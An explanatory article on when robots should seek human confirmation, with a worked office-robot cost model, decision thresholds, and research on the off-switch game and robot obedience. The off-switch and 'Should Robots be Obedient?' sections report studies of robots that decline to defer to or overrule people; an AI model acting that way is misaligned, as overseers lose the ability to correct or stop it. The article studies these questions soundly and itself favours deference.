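# When robots should ask for human confirmation before routine actions

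## What a confirmation request is and what it costs

A robot makes a confirmation request when it asks a person whether it may carry out an action it has already chosen and could start immediately. Robots that tidy, deliver or clean around people perform many small actions a day, and before each one they could act, ask first, or leave the task alone. Asking delays the work and interrupts the person. It can also prevent a mistake, teach the robot what people want, and change how much they trust it. Whoever sets a robot's policy on asking has to weigh these effects, which is hard without first deciding which messages count as requests and which parts of a request to time.

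A routine action is a short, frequent action for which the robot has the means, the access and usually the authority, such as taking a used cup off an office table. Opening a locked cabinet is not routine if the robot has no key, and neither is a once-a-year job like moving the furniture. The definition includes "usually" because "routine" describes a class of actions, and a single action in that class can be unusual without looking it. For example, a robot that has cleared hundreds of cups may come across one that somebody left to hold a seat.

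Robots that question their operators go back at least to work on vehicle teleoperation, in which a person drives a robot remotely. Earlier designs had kept the human in charge throughout, but *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed that the robot work as a peer and make requests of the human. It treated the person as an imprecise and limited source of information, much like the system's other noisy modules.

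### Messages that resemble a confirmation request

A robot asks a clarifying question to find out which option a person meant. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives the example of the instruction "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt. The robot has not yet chosen an action, so it has nothing to confirm. *PARAssist* (2026) sorts the ambiguities in people's requests to service robots by whether they concern the object, the place or direction, or the kind of help. In all of these the instruction is incomplete, so the robot has to guess if it doesn't ask. A robot that skips a confirmation request does what it had planned, so the reason to ask is that the plan may be wrong or the robot may have no right to carry it out.

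A robot calls for help when it cannot do the task. The vehicle that Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe in *Robot as Partner*, for example, could send the message "Stopped due to rollover danger. Can you come over and help?" *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household robots, likewise lists recognizing one's own limits and handling ambiguous instructions as separate skills among its fifteen social skills. The distinction matters when an evaluator measures delay. The tilting vehicle would have stood still whether or not it called anyone, so the message did not cause the delay. A robot that pauses for confirmation could have been working, so all of its waiting time is due to the question.

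A robot can also give notice and leave people a chance to object. For example, it announces that it will clear the table in a minute, and does so unless someone stops it. A confirmation request differs from a notice because silence does not give the robot permission, so its designer must choose in advance a fallback action for when no answer comes in time. If the fallback is to go ahead with the task, the request is a notice, regardless of its wording.

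This can happen without anybody quite intending it. In the system described in *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), each question had an expiry time, and a failure to respond, deliberate or not, could change the robot's behaviour, for example by increasing its autonomy. When eight volunteers drove the robot, some questions expired before the driver noticed them. One driver asked, "Why did it flash and stop?" A driver who hasn't noticed a question has not consented to anything. A designer who wants the robot to act when nobody answers should therefore have some reason to think that people see the message, and should treat it as a notice, which gives weaker protection than a confirmation request.

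These distinctions may matter little to the person at the desk, because every message draws on the same attention. *PACT* (2026), a project on household assistance, reflects this in its prompts, which separate questions about the person's true intent from questions about the robot's proposed task, and give the language model a daily budget and the number of questions asked so far. An office that counted only confirmation requests would underestimate how often its robot interrupts people.

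### Information and authority

A question's wording doesn't reliably show whether a robot is asking for permission or information. Fong and colleagues' robot typically asked its drivers "Can I drive through?" when its range sensors gave conflicting readings about an obstacle, and it always included an image from its forward camera. The robot could have waited, looked for a detour or driven on, but it needed a person to help it see what was ahead. Another message from the same project asked whether a moving figure was an intruder and added that the robot would follow him if the answer was yes, so a factual answer also served as an order.

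A robot that asks for confirmation may be seeking information, authority or both. Information here means a fact that bears on whether the action is a good one, such as whether the owner has finished with a mug. Authority means permission from someone with the right to decide. The mug's owner can supply both with one "yes", which is probably why people confuse them. Other people in the building can supply only one. A colleague at the next desk may know whose papers are on the meeting table but has no right to let the robot throw them away. The facilities manager can authorise the robot to clear the whole room but cannot tell from another floor whether the coffee is still warm.

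Choosing whom to ask is part of the design, and asking the wrong person can do harm. Derner's system is a gate, a component that decides before each step whether the robot executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses it. He defines an instruction as unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody not entitled to give it. He sets the penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction at 2, against 1 for a needless question about a clear one, because a person who insists may lead the robot to execute the unsafe instruction. These penalties are stated preferences, not measurements, but the reasoning also applies in an office. If the robot needs authority to take something, a passer-by's confident "go on, take it" doesn't provide that authority but may still lead the robot to act.

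Most research on robots asking people questions is about requests for information. Derner tabulates eleven earlier gates, and only one lists clarifying and approving as separate outcomes. That gate comes from outside robotics and was evaluated in simulation. Another, for software that operates a phone, has "confirm" as an outcome. Most of the robot gates have a single outcome called "ask" or "clarify". A designer can learn from them how to detect that a robot is unsure, but little about when a robot that is sure still needs someone's consent.

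*Initiation Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that speak first. Many deployed systems score how engaged a person seems and let the robot speak once the score passes a threshold. This treats an estimate as permission, though someone can look at a robot without wanting a greeting from it. The paper proposes that the robot instead make small, reversible, silent probes, gather evidence from the response, and speak first only when a separate authorisation step allows it. This authorisation is looser than an explicit yes, since the robot still infers it from behaviour. But the concern also applies to confirmation requests, because asking the question is itself an intrusion the person has not agreed to.

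Authority has a practical advantage over information because people can give it in advance. A standing permission, such as "always clear paper cups", covers a whole class of later actions until somebody withdraws it. No such answer can settle whether a particular mug is still in use, because that changes by the minute, so a robot with standing permission to clear mugs can still be unsure whether someone is using one.

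### One request through time

Suppose the robot stops beside a half-full mug whose owner is typing two desks away. It signals, perhaps with a light or a spoken word, and waits a while before the owner looks up, understands the question and answers. The robot then starts to clear the mug or moves on, and the owner turns back to the screen and tries to remember what they were writing.

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) gives a timeline for interruptions that closely fits a robot's confirmation request. In its example, a telephone rings during a conversation. The interruption lag is the time from the ring until the person takes the call, and the resumption lag is the time from leaving the call until the person resumes the conversation. For a robot's request, *response lag* is a clearer name for the first interval, which runs from the request until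 the person attends to it. The person then reads or hears the question and replies. The resumption lag is still the time the person needs afterward to get back into the earlier task.

| Stage | What the robot is doing | What the person is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and response lag | Waiting | Still at the earlier task, possibly wrapping it up |
| Exchange | Waiting | Reading or hearing the question, answering |
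| Resumption lag | Acting, or moving on | Getting back into the earlier task |

The robot's delay and the person's lost time overlap only during the exchange. An evaluator who uses only the robot's log will count the response lag and the exchange but miss the person's resumption lag, because the robot is already working again by then. An evaluator who times only the conversation will miss both lags and conclude that a request wastes only a few seconds.

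Response lags of the same length can have different causes. The drivers in Fong and colleagues' study used a handheld screen on which a small indicator blinked when the robot had a question. They had to notice it, tap to fetch the question and enter a reply. The last two steps interrupted whatever they were doing. Some drivers put questions off for a long time, especially while steering through clutter, while others stopped to answer at once. One driver missed several questions and said afterwards she would have answered right away if she had noticed the flashing. A more conspicuous signal would have helped her, but not the drivers who had seen the indicator and were busy, and it might well have made their driving worse.

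A delay before the person answers can also be useful. Trafton and colleagues argue that people use the interval after an alert to memorize where they were in their task and what they meant to do next. In their experiment, people who had an eight-second warning resumed faster than people who had none. If this carries over to robots, part of the response lag shortens the resumption lag, and a robot that presses for an instant answer saves its own time but makes the person slower to resume. Only the time after the person notices the robot's signal has this benefit.

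Answering a robot's request can take more than time. Trafton and colleagues point out that a person may forget the suspended task entirely, but that an interruption can sometimes help by relieving boredom. In *Exploring the cost of interruptions in human robot teaming* (2023), people found a robot that interrupted them significantly less helpful, even though their performance on a secondary task fell only slightly. *Interruption cost* therefore includes the time and effort a person spends answering, and the errors and annoyance that result. It varies with *interruptibility*, which is how acceptable an interruption is to a person at a given moment. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) had a mobile robot predict interruptibility before it approached anyone.

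The robot's side needs a price as well. An idle robot is worth something, though in most offices much less than an idle employee. The *cost of asking* puts both sides into one unit, seconds of human time:

cost of asking = interruption cost + (robot's waiting time × value of a robot second in human seconds)

The response lag adds to this sum only through the robot's waiting time, because the person keeps working during the lag. A robot that can clear another table before the reply arrives therefore has a lower cost of asking than one that stands beside the mug, even if the replies take equally long.

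### An office robot that clears tables

All the calculations use one example. An office robot clears 60 objects in a round and needs 20 seconds for each, so a round without questions or travel takes 20 minutes. The table lists three of the objects the robot encounters. Every figure is an assumption chosen to be plausible and to keep the arithmetic easy, and none comes from a study.

| Object | Benefit if clearing is wanted | Chance that clearing is unwanted | Loss if it is unwanted |
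|---|---|---|---|
| Used paper cup | 20 s | 2% | 120 s |
| Half-full mug | 20 s | 30% | 120 s |
| Loose papers on a meeting table | 60 s | 5% | 3,600 s |

The benefit of removing an object is the time the robot saves people when somebody wanted it gone. The loss is the time people spend recovering from a mistake, such as two minutes to fetch another drink or an hour to reconstruct meeting notes. The cup and the mug have the same benefit and loss and differ only in how likely the robot is to be wrong. Removing the papers is far less likely to be a mistake than removing the mug, but the mistake would take thirty times as long to fix.

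A request takes 20 seconds of the person's time, 5 for the exchange and 15 to get back to the interrupted task. The robot also waits 50 seconds between its signal and the end of the answer. In the example, a robot second is worth a tenth of a human one, so the wait adds 5 seconds, for a total of 25 whichever object the question is about. This total leaves out errors and annoyance, so it is probably too low for anyone whom the robot asks several times a day.

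## Choosing between acting, asking and leaving the task alone

A robot that has picked out an object can clear it, ask about it or leave it, and a designer can compare these options by working out what each is worth on average. Let b be the benefit if people want the object gone, p the chance that they don't, and L the loss if the robot takes it anyway. Acting at once is then worth

act = (1 − p)b − pL

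If the robot asks, people still get the benefit whenever they want the action. When they don't want it, they refuse with probability q, the catch rate, so the loss occurs only in the unwanted cases that slip through. Every question also has a price c, the cost of asking:

ask = (1 − p)b − p(1 − q)L − c

Leaving the object alone is worth 0, because b and L both describe changes from an untouched table. The robot should take the option with the highest value.

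The formulas assume that nobody refuses an action they want and that somebody always answers. They also count each answer as useful for only one object, although it can settle later cases too. To use them, the designer has to be willing to convert annoyance, spoiled notes and a colleague's lost minute into seconds and add them up.

With a perfectly attentive person (q = 1) and a cost of asking of 25 seconds, the assumed figures for the office robot give these values:

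| Object | Act | Ask | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used paper cup | 17.2 s | −5.4 s | 0 s | Act |
| Half-full mug | −22 s | −11 s | 0 s | Leave |
| Loose papers | −123 s | 32 s | 0 s | Ask |

For the papers, the expected benefit of acting is 95% of 60 seconds, or 57 seconds, and the expected loss is 5% of 3,600 seconds, or 180 seconds, so acting is worth −123 seconds. Asking removes the loss but takes 25 seconds, so it is worth 32 seconds.

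The robot should not ask about the mug, even though that is the object it is least sure about. Clearing the mug saves people at most 20 seconds and the question takes 25, so they would lose time even if the answer were certain to be "yes". When a question takes longer than the time a small chore would save, the robot's doubt is a reason to leave the chore undone.

This is also why a single confidence threshold is a poor rule. A robot told to ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10% would ask about the mug and clear the papers without asking, when it should leave the mug alone and ask about the papers. Its two choices are worth a total of −134 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for the better ones.

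Subtracting one formula from another gives a quicker test. Asking is better than acting when pqL, the loss that the question prevents, is greater than c. If answers are always correct, asking is better than leaving the task alone when (1 − p)b, the expected benefit, is greater than c. Asking is the best choice only when both conditions hold. With c at 25 seconds, the papers meet both conditions (180 and 57 seconds), the mug meets only the first (36 and 14 seconds), and the cup meets neither.

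The result for the mug changes if the mug's owner has just finished a task and has nothing to resume. Without the 15 seconds of resumption lag, the time lost to asking falls to 10 seconds. Asking is then worth 4 seconds and becomes the best choice.

### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Software designers worked out this comparison before roboticists applied it to office robots. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's e-mail and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help with the message on the screen. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

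Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of each option is a straight line. Doing nothing is best when that probability is near zero, and acting is best when it is near one. Asking usually falls between them at both extremes, because a needless question is less bad than an unwanted action, and asking before a wanted action is worse than just acting. The lines cross at two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

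Horvitz's probability is 1 − p in the notation used here. The office robot should clear the papers if it is more than 99.3% sure that people want them gone, leave them if it is less than 41.7% sure, and ask if it is anywhere in between. For an object with the stakes of the cup or the mug, asking is never the best choice, so the robot should act if it is more than about 86% sure and otherwise leave the object alone. The range for asking disappears once c exceeds bL/(b + L), which is 17 seconds for the cup and the mug and 59 seconds for the papers.

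The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting is lower. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, so they didn't have to assign a number to every outcome. An office could likewise set its robot's thresholds for each type of object, although these would still imply a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

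Two other features of LookOut carry over to robots. If the user ignored a question, the program waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, leaving the task alone. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user finish. Horvitz's principle was that a program should do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain.

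The office robot might do less by moving the papers to a labelled tray, where their owner can find them the next morning. If that cuts the loss from an hour to two minutes (an assumed figure), the expected loss falls from 180 seconds to 6. Acting is then worth 51 seconds, while asking is still worth 32. The robot no longer needs to ask because the action is easy to undo, so a designer should look for a reversible version of a task before working on how the robot asks.

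Horvitz reports studies of timing, but no comparison of the thresholds with a simpler rule. Silva, Melo and Veloso made such a comparison in *Adaptive Symbiotic Collaboration for Targeted Complex Manipulation Tasks*, for a robot arm that has to reach a target set by a person, such as a cup to pour into. The robot can try the motion with the target where it is or ask the person to move it, and it picks the option with the lowest total of expected execution cost and burden on the person. The robot is asking for help rather than confirmation, but the calculation is the same.

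A simulation with 1,000 random target positions compared this policy with always asking and never asking. Choosing case by case had the lowest average cost, and its advantage was largest where the two fixed policies did about equally well. The simulation scored the robot using the same costs the robot used to decide, so this policy was almost certain to do best. The result still helps a designer see when choosing case by case is worthwhile. If the cost of asking is very low or very high, a fixed policy does nearly as well and the robot hardly needs to estimate anything.

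### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar comparison, but to study whether a robot has any reason to let a person switch it off. The robot in the model can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how much the person would value the action. U denotes that value, and being switched off has a value of 0.

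In the office the stakes are lower, since a refusal only means that the papers stay on the table, but the structure is the same. A robot that decides alone can do no better than act if U is positive on average and stop if it is negative. That is worth max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. A rational person who knows U permits the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting for that person is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is the difference:

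gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from asking is never negative, because the person goes along with the robot's best guess when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative value to someone who can choose how to use it.

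For the papers, U is 60 seconds with probability 95% and −3,600 seconds with probability 5%. Its average is −123 seconds, so a robot deciding alone would leave the papers and get 0. A person who sees the question permits only the wanted clearings, so deferring gains an average of 57 seconds, or 32 after subtracting 25 for asking. Deferring gains 14 seconds for the mug and 2.4 for the cup, both less than the 25 subtracted for asking.

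So the game supports asking every time only if questions take no time or effort. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the original result and credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing it. The time and effort may be small enough to ignore for a robot that could start an emergency shutdown or a dangerous manoeuvre, but usually not for one that clears 60 objects in a round.

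The game also shows why the robot's uncertainty has to be accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the gain from deferring grows as the robot becomes less certain of U and shrinks as its average estimate of U moves away from zero. But in their simulations, too much uncertainty reduced the value the robot produced, and reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The office robot can easily make both kinds of error. Suppose it estimates the chance that clearing the papers is a mistake at 0.5% when it is really 5%. Acting then appears to be worth 41.7 seconds and asking 34.7, so the robot clears the papers, and people lose 123 seconds on average. If it estimates the chance of a mistake with paper cups at 20% when it is really 2%, every other option looks worse than leaving them, and the cups pile up. A good rule for asking is therefore of little use without a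 good estimate of p.

### When the person's answer may be wrong

One objection to having robots defer to people is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

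Asking helps only if the person's answer depends on whether the action is a good one. If the answer is unrelated to U, the robot does at least as well by choosing the better of acting and leaving the task alone. This is the case when someone approves everything out of habit. With q = 0, the value of asking is the value of acting minus c, because the robot acts just as it would have without asking, but also interrupts someone.

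Most people judge better than the toddler but worse than the perfect judge, and the rule shows how good they need to be. For the papers, asking is worth 32 − 180(1 − q) seconds, where q is the share of unwanted clearings the person catches, so asking beats leaving the papers alone only if q is at least 82%. Between 14% and 82%, asking is better than clearing the papers unasked, but leaving them is better than either. An evaluator who compared asking only with acting would conclude that a half-attentive person makes the robot safe to use on papers, although the office would do better to keep the robot away from them. Whether people still catch 82% of unwanted clearings after fifty questions has to be measured.

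People can also refuse something they want. If they refuse one wanted clearing in ten, the value of asking about the papers falls by another 5.7 seconds, to 26.3 seconds. Such refusals matter less than missed mistakes when L is much larger than b, but for small chores they can cause the larger loss.

The kind of mistakes people make matters as well as the number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" person, who errs often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. Such a person would be reliable about the papers and careless about the cups, which is roughly what a designer would want. But someone who has stopped reading the questions may approve the papers as readily as the cups. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that people err only in this way, and designers should probably drop it too until they have evidence about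 the people who will answer.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate, even if that means disobeying. They proved that when the person isn't perfectly rational, the best robot of the second kind outperforms the obedient one. In their simulations, its advantage grew as it saw more orders, while the share of orders it followed fell. When the person was less rational, the advantage was eventually larger but took longer to appear, because the orders were noisier evidence.

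That proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people can care about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, it obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases would have done better to follow every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, but it still did better than a robot that follows every order. They conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

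This caution is warranted in an office. A robot might model how full a mug is and how long it has stood there, but not that people use mugs to hold seats. It would then treat a refusal as a mistake and take the mug, and it would be most confident in the cases its model leaves out. A designer can allow for human error without letting the robot overrule anyone, which matters because a robot that ignores a "no" isn't asking for confirmation. A low catch rate is a reason to ask less and leave more objects alone, or to ask someone better placed to answer.

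*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences might not defer to them. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. For the office robot, the rule above deals with the first problem by giving value to answers. The second remains, because people sometimes say yes just to get rid of the robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a robot will not leave the decision to people of limited rationality unless its model includes uncertainty.

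Sometimes the person's judgement is sound but the robot has information the person lacks. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running the code scores between 5 and −5 points, depending on the version of the code and the version of the system. If the assistant always asks, and the user answers as well as possible without seeing the code, they average 1 point. If the assistant runs the older code without asking, because it does little harm on the wrong system, and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer, they average 1.75.

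Garber and colleagues also proved that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This is a reason for a robot to include what it has observed in its question. If it only asks "May I clear this mug?", somebody who last looked at the table an hour ago has to guess. If the robot adds that the mug has been there since yesterday and that its owner has gone home, the person can combine that with what they know about the owner. Partial information isn't always an improvement, though. In some of the games, telling the person more made it best for the assistant to defer less often.

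### Pricing messages over a whole task

The rule so far treats each question as if it were the only one. In practice, a second question a minute after the first is more annoying than the first, and the answer to one question changes what the robot should do next. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents CommPlan, which handles both by planning the robot's movements and messages together.

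The test task was preparing four meals in a small kitchen. A person made and wrapped sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice, and the two could not safely work at the same spot at the same time. The robot could say what it was about to do, ask where the person was going, or ask them to make the next sandwich at a particular place. It could see where the person was but had to infer where they were heading.

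Unhelkar and colleagues modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when part of the situation is hidden. The robot keeps a probability for each place the person might be heading, updates these as the person moves or speaks, and looks for the sequence of movements and messages with the best expected total score. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve what the robot does next. The researchers assumed that the person would respond to 90% of questions and that 90% of the responses the robot heard would be true, so about one question in five would not get a correct answer.

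The price of a message depended on how recently the robot had last spoken:

cost of a message = ρa × exp[(1 − t/h) × log ρb]

Here t is the time since the last message, and h is the length of an "interruption interval", after which the cost stays at its minimum, ρa. In the kitchen, h was 3 seconds, ρa was 1 and ρb was 15. A message sent immediately after another therefore cost 15 points, one sent 1.5 seconds later cost about 4, and one sent after 3 seconds or more cost 1. Unhelkar and colleagues chose these numbers by hand to suit the task. They describe the cost of communication as a crucial but under-explored problem.

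Fifteen people each worked with three versions of the robot. One never spoke, one used CommPlan, and one followed rules the developers had written, such as asking where the person was going when no destination had a probability of at least 35%. The reward in the table is negative because the team lost points for collisions and for every moment until the meals were ready.

| Robot | Average reward | Time to finish | Messages from the robot |
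|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned a significantly better reward than the silent robot (p < 0.05) and the rule-following robot (p < 0.01). It spoke about once more per task than the rule-following robot, so the benefit came from choosing better messages and moments rather than from speaking less. The rule-following robot did slightly worse on average than the silent one, but the difference was small compared with the spread of the results.

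The evidence that people benefit is weaker. Differences in completion time (p = 0.11) and in how people rated the robots were not statistically significant. The study was also small, and the robot's messages were about coordination. None of them asked permission for an action, so the experiment supports the method of planning messages but provides little evidence about confirmation requests.

The penalty formula is easy to borrow, however. Assume that the penalty for a question from the office robot is 25 seconds if it hasn't asked anything for ten minutes, and five times as much immediately after another question. After five minutes, the penalty is about 56 seconds. A second stack of papers found five minutes after the first would then be worth asking about by a margin of only one second. The robot should leave any stack found sooner where it is, at least until it comes back. The robot could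 also save up its questions and ask one person several at once, an option the simple rule doesn't include.

### Where adding up seconds fails

Some actions need permission regardless of the expected losses. For example, a robot might be able to make a dozing visitor more comfortable by lifting their arm off the edge of a table. Suppose the benefit is 60 seconds, the loss if the visitor objects is 3,600 seconds, and only one visitor in 200 would object. Asking would prevent an expected loss of 18 seconds but add a loss of 25, so under the rule the robot would lift the arm without asking.

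Raising the loss doesn't solve the problem. With a loss of 36,000 seconds, the robot will still act unasked once the chance of an objection falls below 0.07%. With any finite loss, it will skip the question when the answer is nearly certain to be yes. But people's right to a say over their own bodies still holds when everyone can guess the answer, and much the same applies to entering a private room. In such cases, the designer should rule out acting unasked, so that the robot can only ask or do nothing. Standing permission from the right person can also meet the requirement to ask.

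Work on the off-switch problem formalizes this idea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose utility does not depend on the task the robot is helping with. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one. With such utilities, no number of saved seconds could outweigh the command. Preferences are incomplete when a person can't rank two options, a possibility that *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also covers under the name incomparability. If someone can't say how much tidiness would make up for a robot in their bedroom, the robot has no rate for converting the intrusion into seconds.

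A designer who follows this approach still has to draw up the list of protected actions, and reasonable people will disagree about what belongs on it. For example, a rule about touching people would also cover brushing against a sleeve in a crowded corridor. If the list is too long, the robot will ask about everything, and people may stop paying attention even to the important questions.

Rare, very large losses cause a different difficulty. Suppose that one discarded object in 100,000 is irreplaceable, such as a sample that took 1,000 hours of work to prepare. The expected loss is then 36 seconds per object, which is more than the time lost by asking. If the rate is really one in 200,000, the expected loss is 18 seconds and the robot shouldn't ask. The decision depends on a difference that nobody in the office could measure, since the robot would come across one such object only about every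 1,700 rounds on average.

It would be better here not to rely on the estimate. The office can keep the robot out of the laboratory, or have it hold everything it removes for a week before disposal. Neither measure depends on whether the rate is one in 100,000 or half that. An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. An office may accept losing an occasional hour if the robot saves more time overall, but a researcher whose sample is thrown away bears that whole loss.

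The person who answers a robot's question is often not the one who benefits. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) studied how people respond to this in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*. Their model, DECOP, has a computer interrupt its human partner when their expected combined gain is positive. They tested it with 26 people over 768 rounds of a board game in which the computer could ask where its own target was. Answering used up a turn for both players and directly helped only the computer, but the two shared a score.

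When the joint gain was large, people agreed about 80% to 95% of the time. When it was small, they seemed to give more weight to what they would lose by answering. Early in the game, when that loss was greatest, they accepted only 27% of requests that offered a small joint gain. Late in the game they accepted 81%, and they also became more willing to accept requests that left the pair worse off. Their own loss predicted their answers better than the computer's benefit did. They were also more willing to accept small-gain requests if they believed their partner was human, with 72% agreeing early in the game, although the partner was always a computer.

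If people give their own burden more weight even when they share the score, an office worker is unlikely to give hers less weight when the papers belong to a stranger. A robot that adds up everyone's seconds equally may also keep asking the same helpful colleague because her quick answers keep the total low. The designer can give the answering person's time extra weight. Counting her 20 seconds double raises the total for asking about the papers to 45 seconds, and asking still has a net benefit of 12 seconds. Counting them three times raises the total to 65, and the robot should leave the papers alone unless it can ask their owner.

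## Measuring how requests lengthen the task

The worked example assumes that the robot waits 50 seconds for each answer. An office can measure its own figure, but a longer completion time doesn't show that requests caused the delay. If a round runs five minutes over, the robot may have spent five minutes waiting for answers, or it may have found more cups than usual or a chair in its way. To separate the effect of requests from other delays, an evaluator needs a log of every request and a comparable round without requests.

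### Logging a request

The log should record when the robot could have started the action, as well as when it signalled and when it got an answer. Otherwise the evaluator will miss the time the robot spends preparing its question. For a stack of loose papers in the example, the log might look like this (all times are assumptions):

| Time | Event | Interval since the last event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot has chosen the papers and could start clearing them | |
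| 3 s | The robot sends its question | 3 s of preparation |
| 48 s | The owner looks up | 45 s of response lag |
| 53 s | The owner finishes answering | 5 s of exchange |
| 55 s | The robot starts clearing | 2 s to turn back to the papers |

The robot still waits 50 seconds from the signal to the end of the answer. It spends another 5 seconds preparing the question and turning back to the papers, so the request delays it by 55 seconds. The extra 5 seconds of robot time are worth half a second of human time, too little to change any of the earlier choices.

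Recording the response lag separately from the exchange helps because a better moment or signal may shorten the lag, while simpler wording may shorten the exchange. The robot may not be able to tell when the person noticed its request. If people answer on a phone, the tap that opens the question gives a usable time, but if they answer aloud, someone may have to find the moment in a video recording.

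The log also has to include unanswered requests. Suppose the owners of five stacks answer as in the table, but the sixth owner never does, and the robot waits 300 seconds and then leaves the papers. The answered requests take 55 seconds each, but the average over all six is 97 seconds. An evaluator who looked only at the answered requests would miss more than half of the total delay.

### Comparing rounds with and without requests

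In the comparison round, the robot should find the same kinds of objects in the same places and clear them without asking. Since it would wrongly clear some of them, the evaluator should use objects that nobody needs.

The order of the rounds matters if people take part in the work, because they get faster with practice. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 people assembled Lego kits with a robot three times, under a different condition each time. Assembly took 585 seconds on average in the first trial and 519 in the third. This 66-second gain was slightly larger than the biggest difference between conditions, 62 seconds. The researchers could still compare the conditions because they had balanced the order across participants.

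Completion time can also mislead when the amount of work the robot does varies between rounds. Each refusal saves the 20 seconds the robot would have spent clearing the object, so a round with many refusals may look fast. A robot that throws away papers without asking also finishes on time, even if the owner then spends an hour reconstructing them. The evaluator should report the number of objects cleared and the time people spent on corrections alongside the completion time.

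### The delay over a whole round

A wait lengthens the round only if the robot has nothing else useful to do in the meantime:

round time = clearing time + time spent handling requests + waiting time the robot cannot use

In the example, clearing 60 objects takes 1,200 seconds and handling a request takes 5 seconds. Suppose six of the objects are stacks of loose papers, the only objects worth asking about, and people approve every request.

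| Policy | Time for the round | Share of the round the robot spends idle |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1,200 s | 0% |
| Ask about all 60 objects and wait each time | 4,500 s | 67% |
| Ask about six objects and wait each time | 1,530 s | 20% |
| Ask about six objects and clear others while waiting | about 1,230 s | about 0% |

Asking about every object lengthens a 20-minute round to 75 minutes. Asking only about the six objects that need a question removes 90% of the added time, and working during the waits removes most of the rest. A designer can therefore remove most of the delay without making anyone answer faster.

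The last figure holds only if the robot has other work within reach while it waits. If it leaves its last question until everything else is done, it has to wait idle for the answer and the round takes 1,280 seconds, so it should look for doubtful objects early. Going back to an object also takes time, so leaving to work elsewhere is worthwhile only if it adds less than 50 seconds of travel, which is likely within one room but less likely between floors.

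Small delays are hard to detect by comparing total round times. If round times vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 120 seconds (another assumption), a handful of rounds under each policy should be enough to detect a delay of 330 seconds. Detecting a 30-second delay with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 250 rounds under each policy, but a delay that small can be measured directly from the log.

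The comparison is still useful because it includes effects missing from a log of waiting times. Messages can even speed up a task by improving coordination, as may have happened in the kitchen experiment by Unhelkar and colleagues.

### Idle time and simultaneous activity

When a person and a robot share a task, researchers often measure how smoothly they work together, which they call team fluency. *Human idle time* is the share of the task during which the person has nothing to do, usually because the robot hasn't finished something. *Robot idle time* is the equivalent share for the robot, and *simultaneous activity* is the share during which both are working. Some researchers also measure *functional delay*, the time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next, which is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished.

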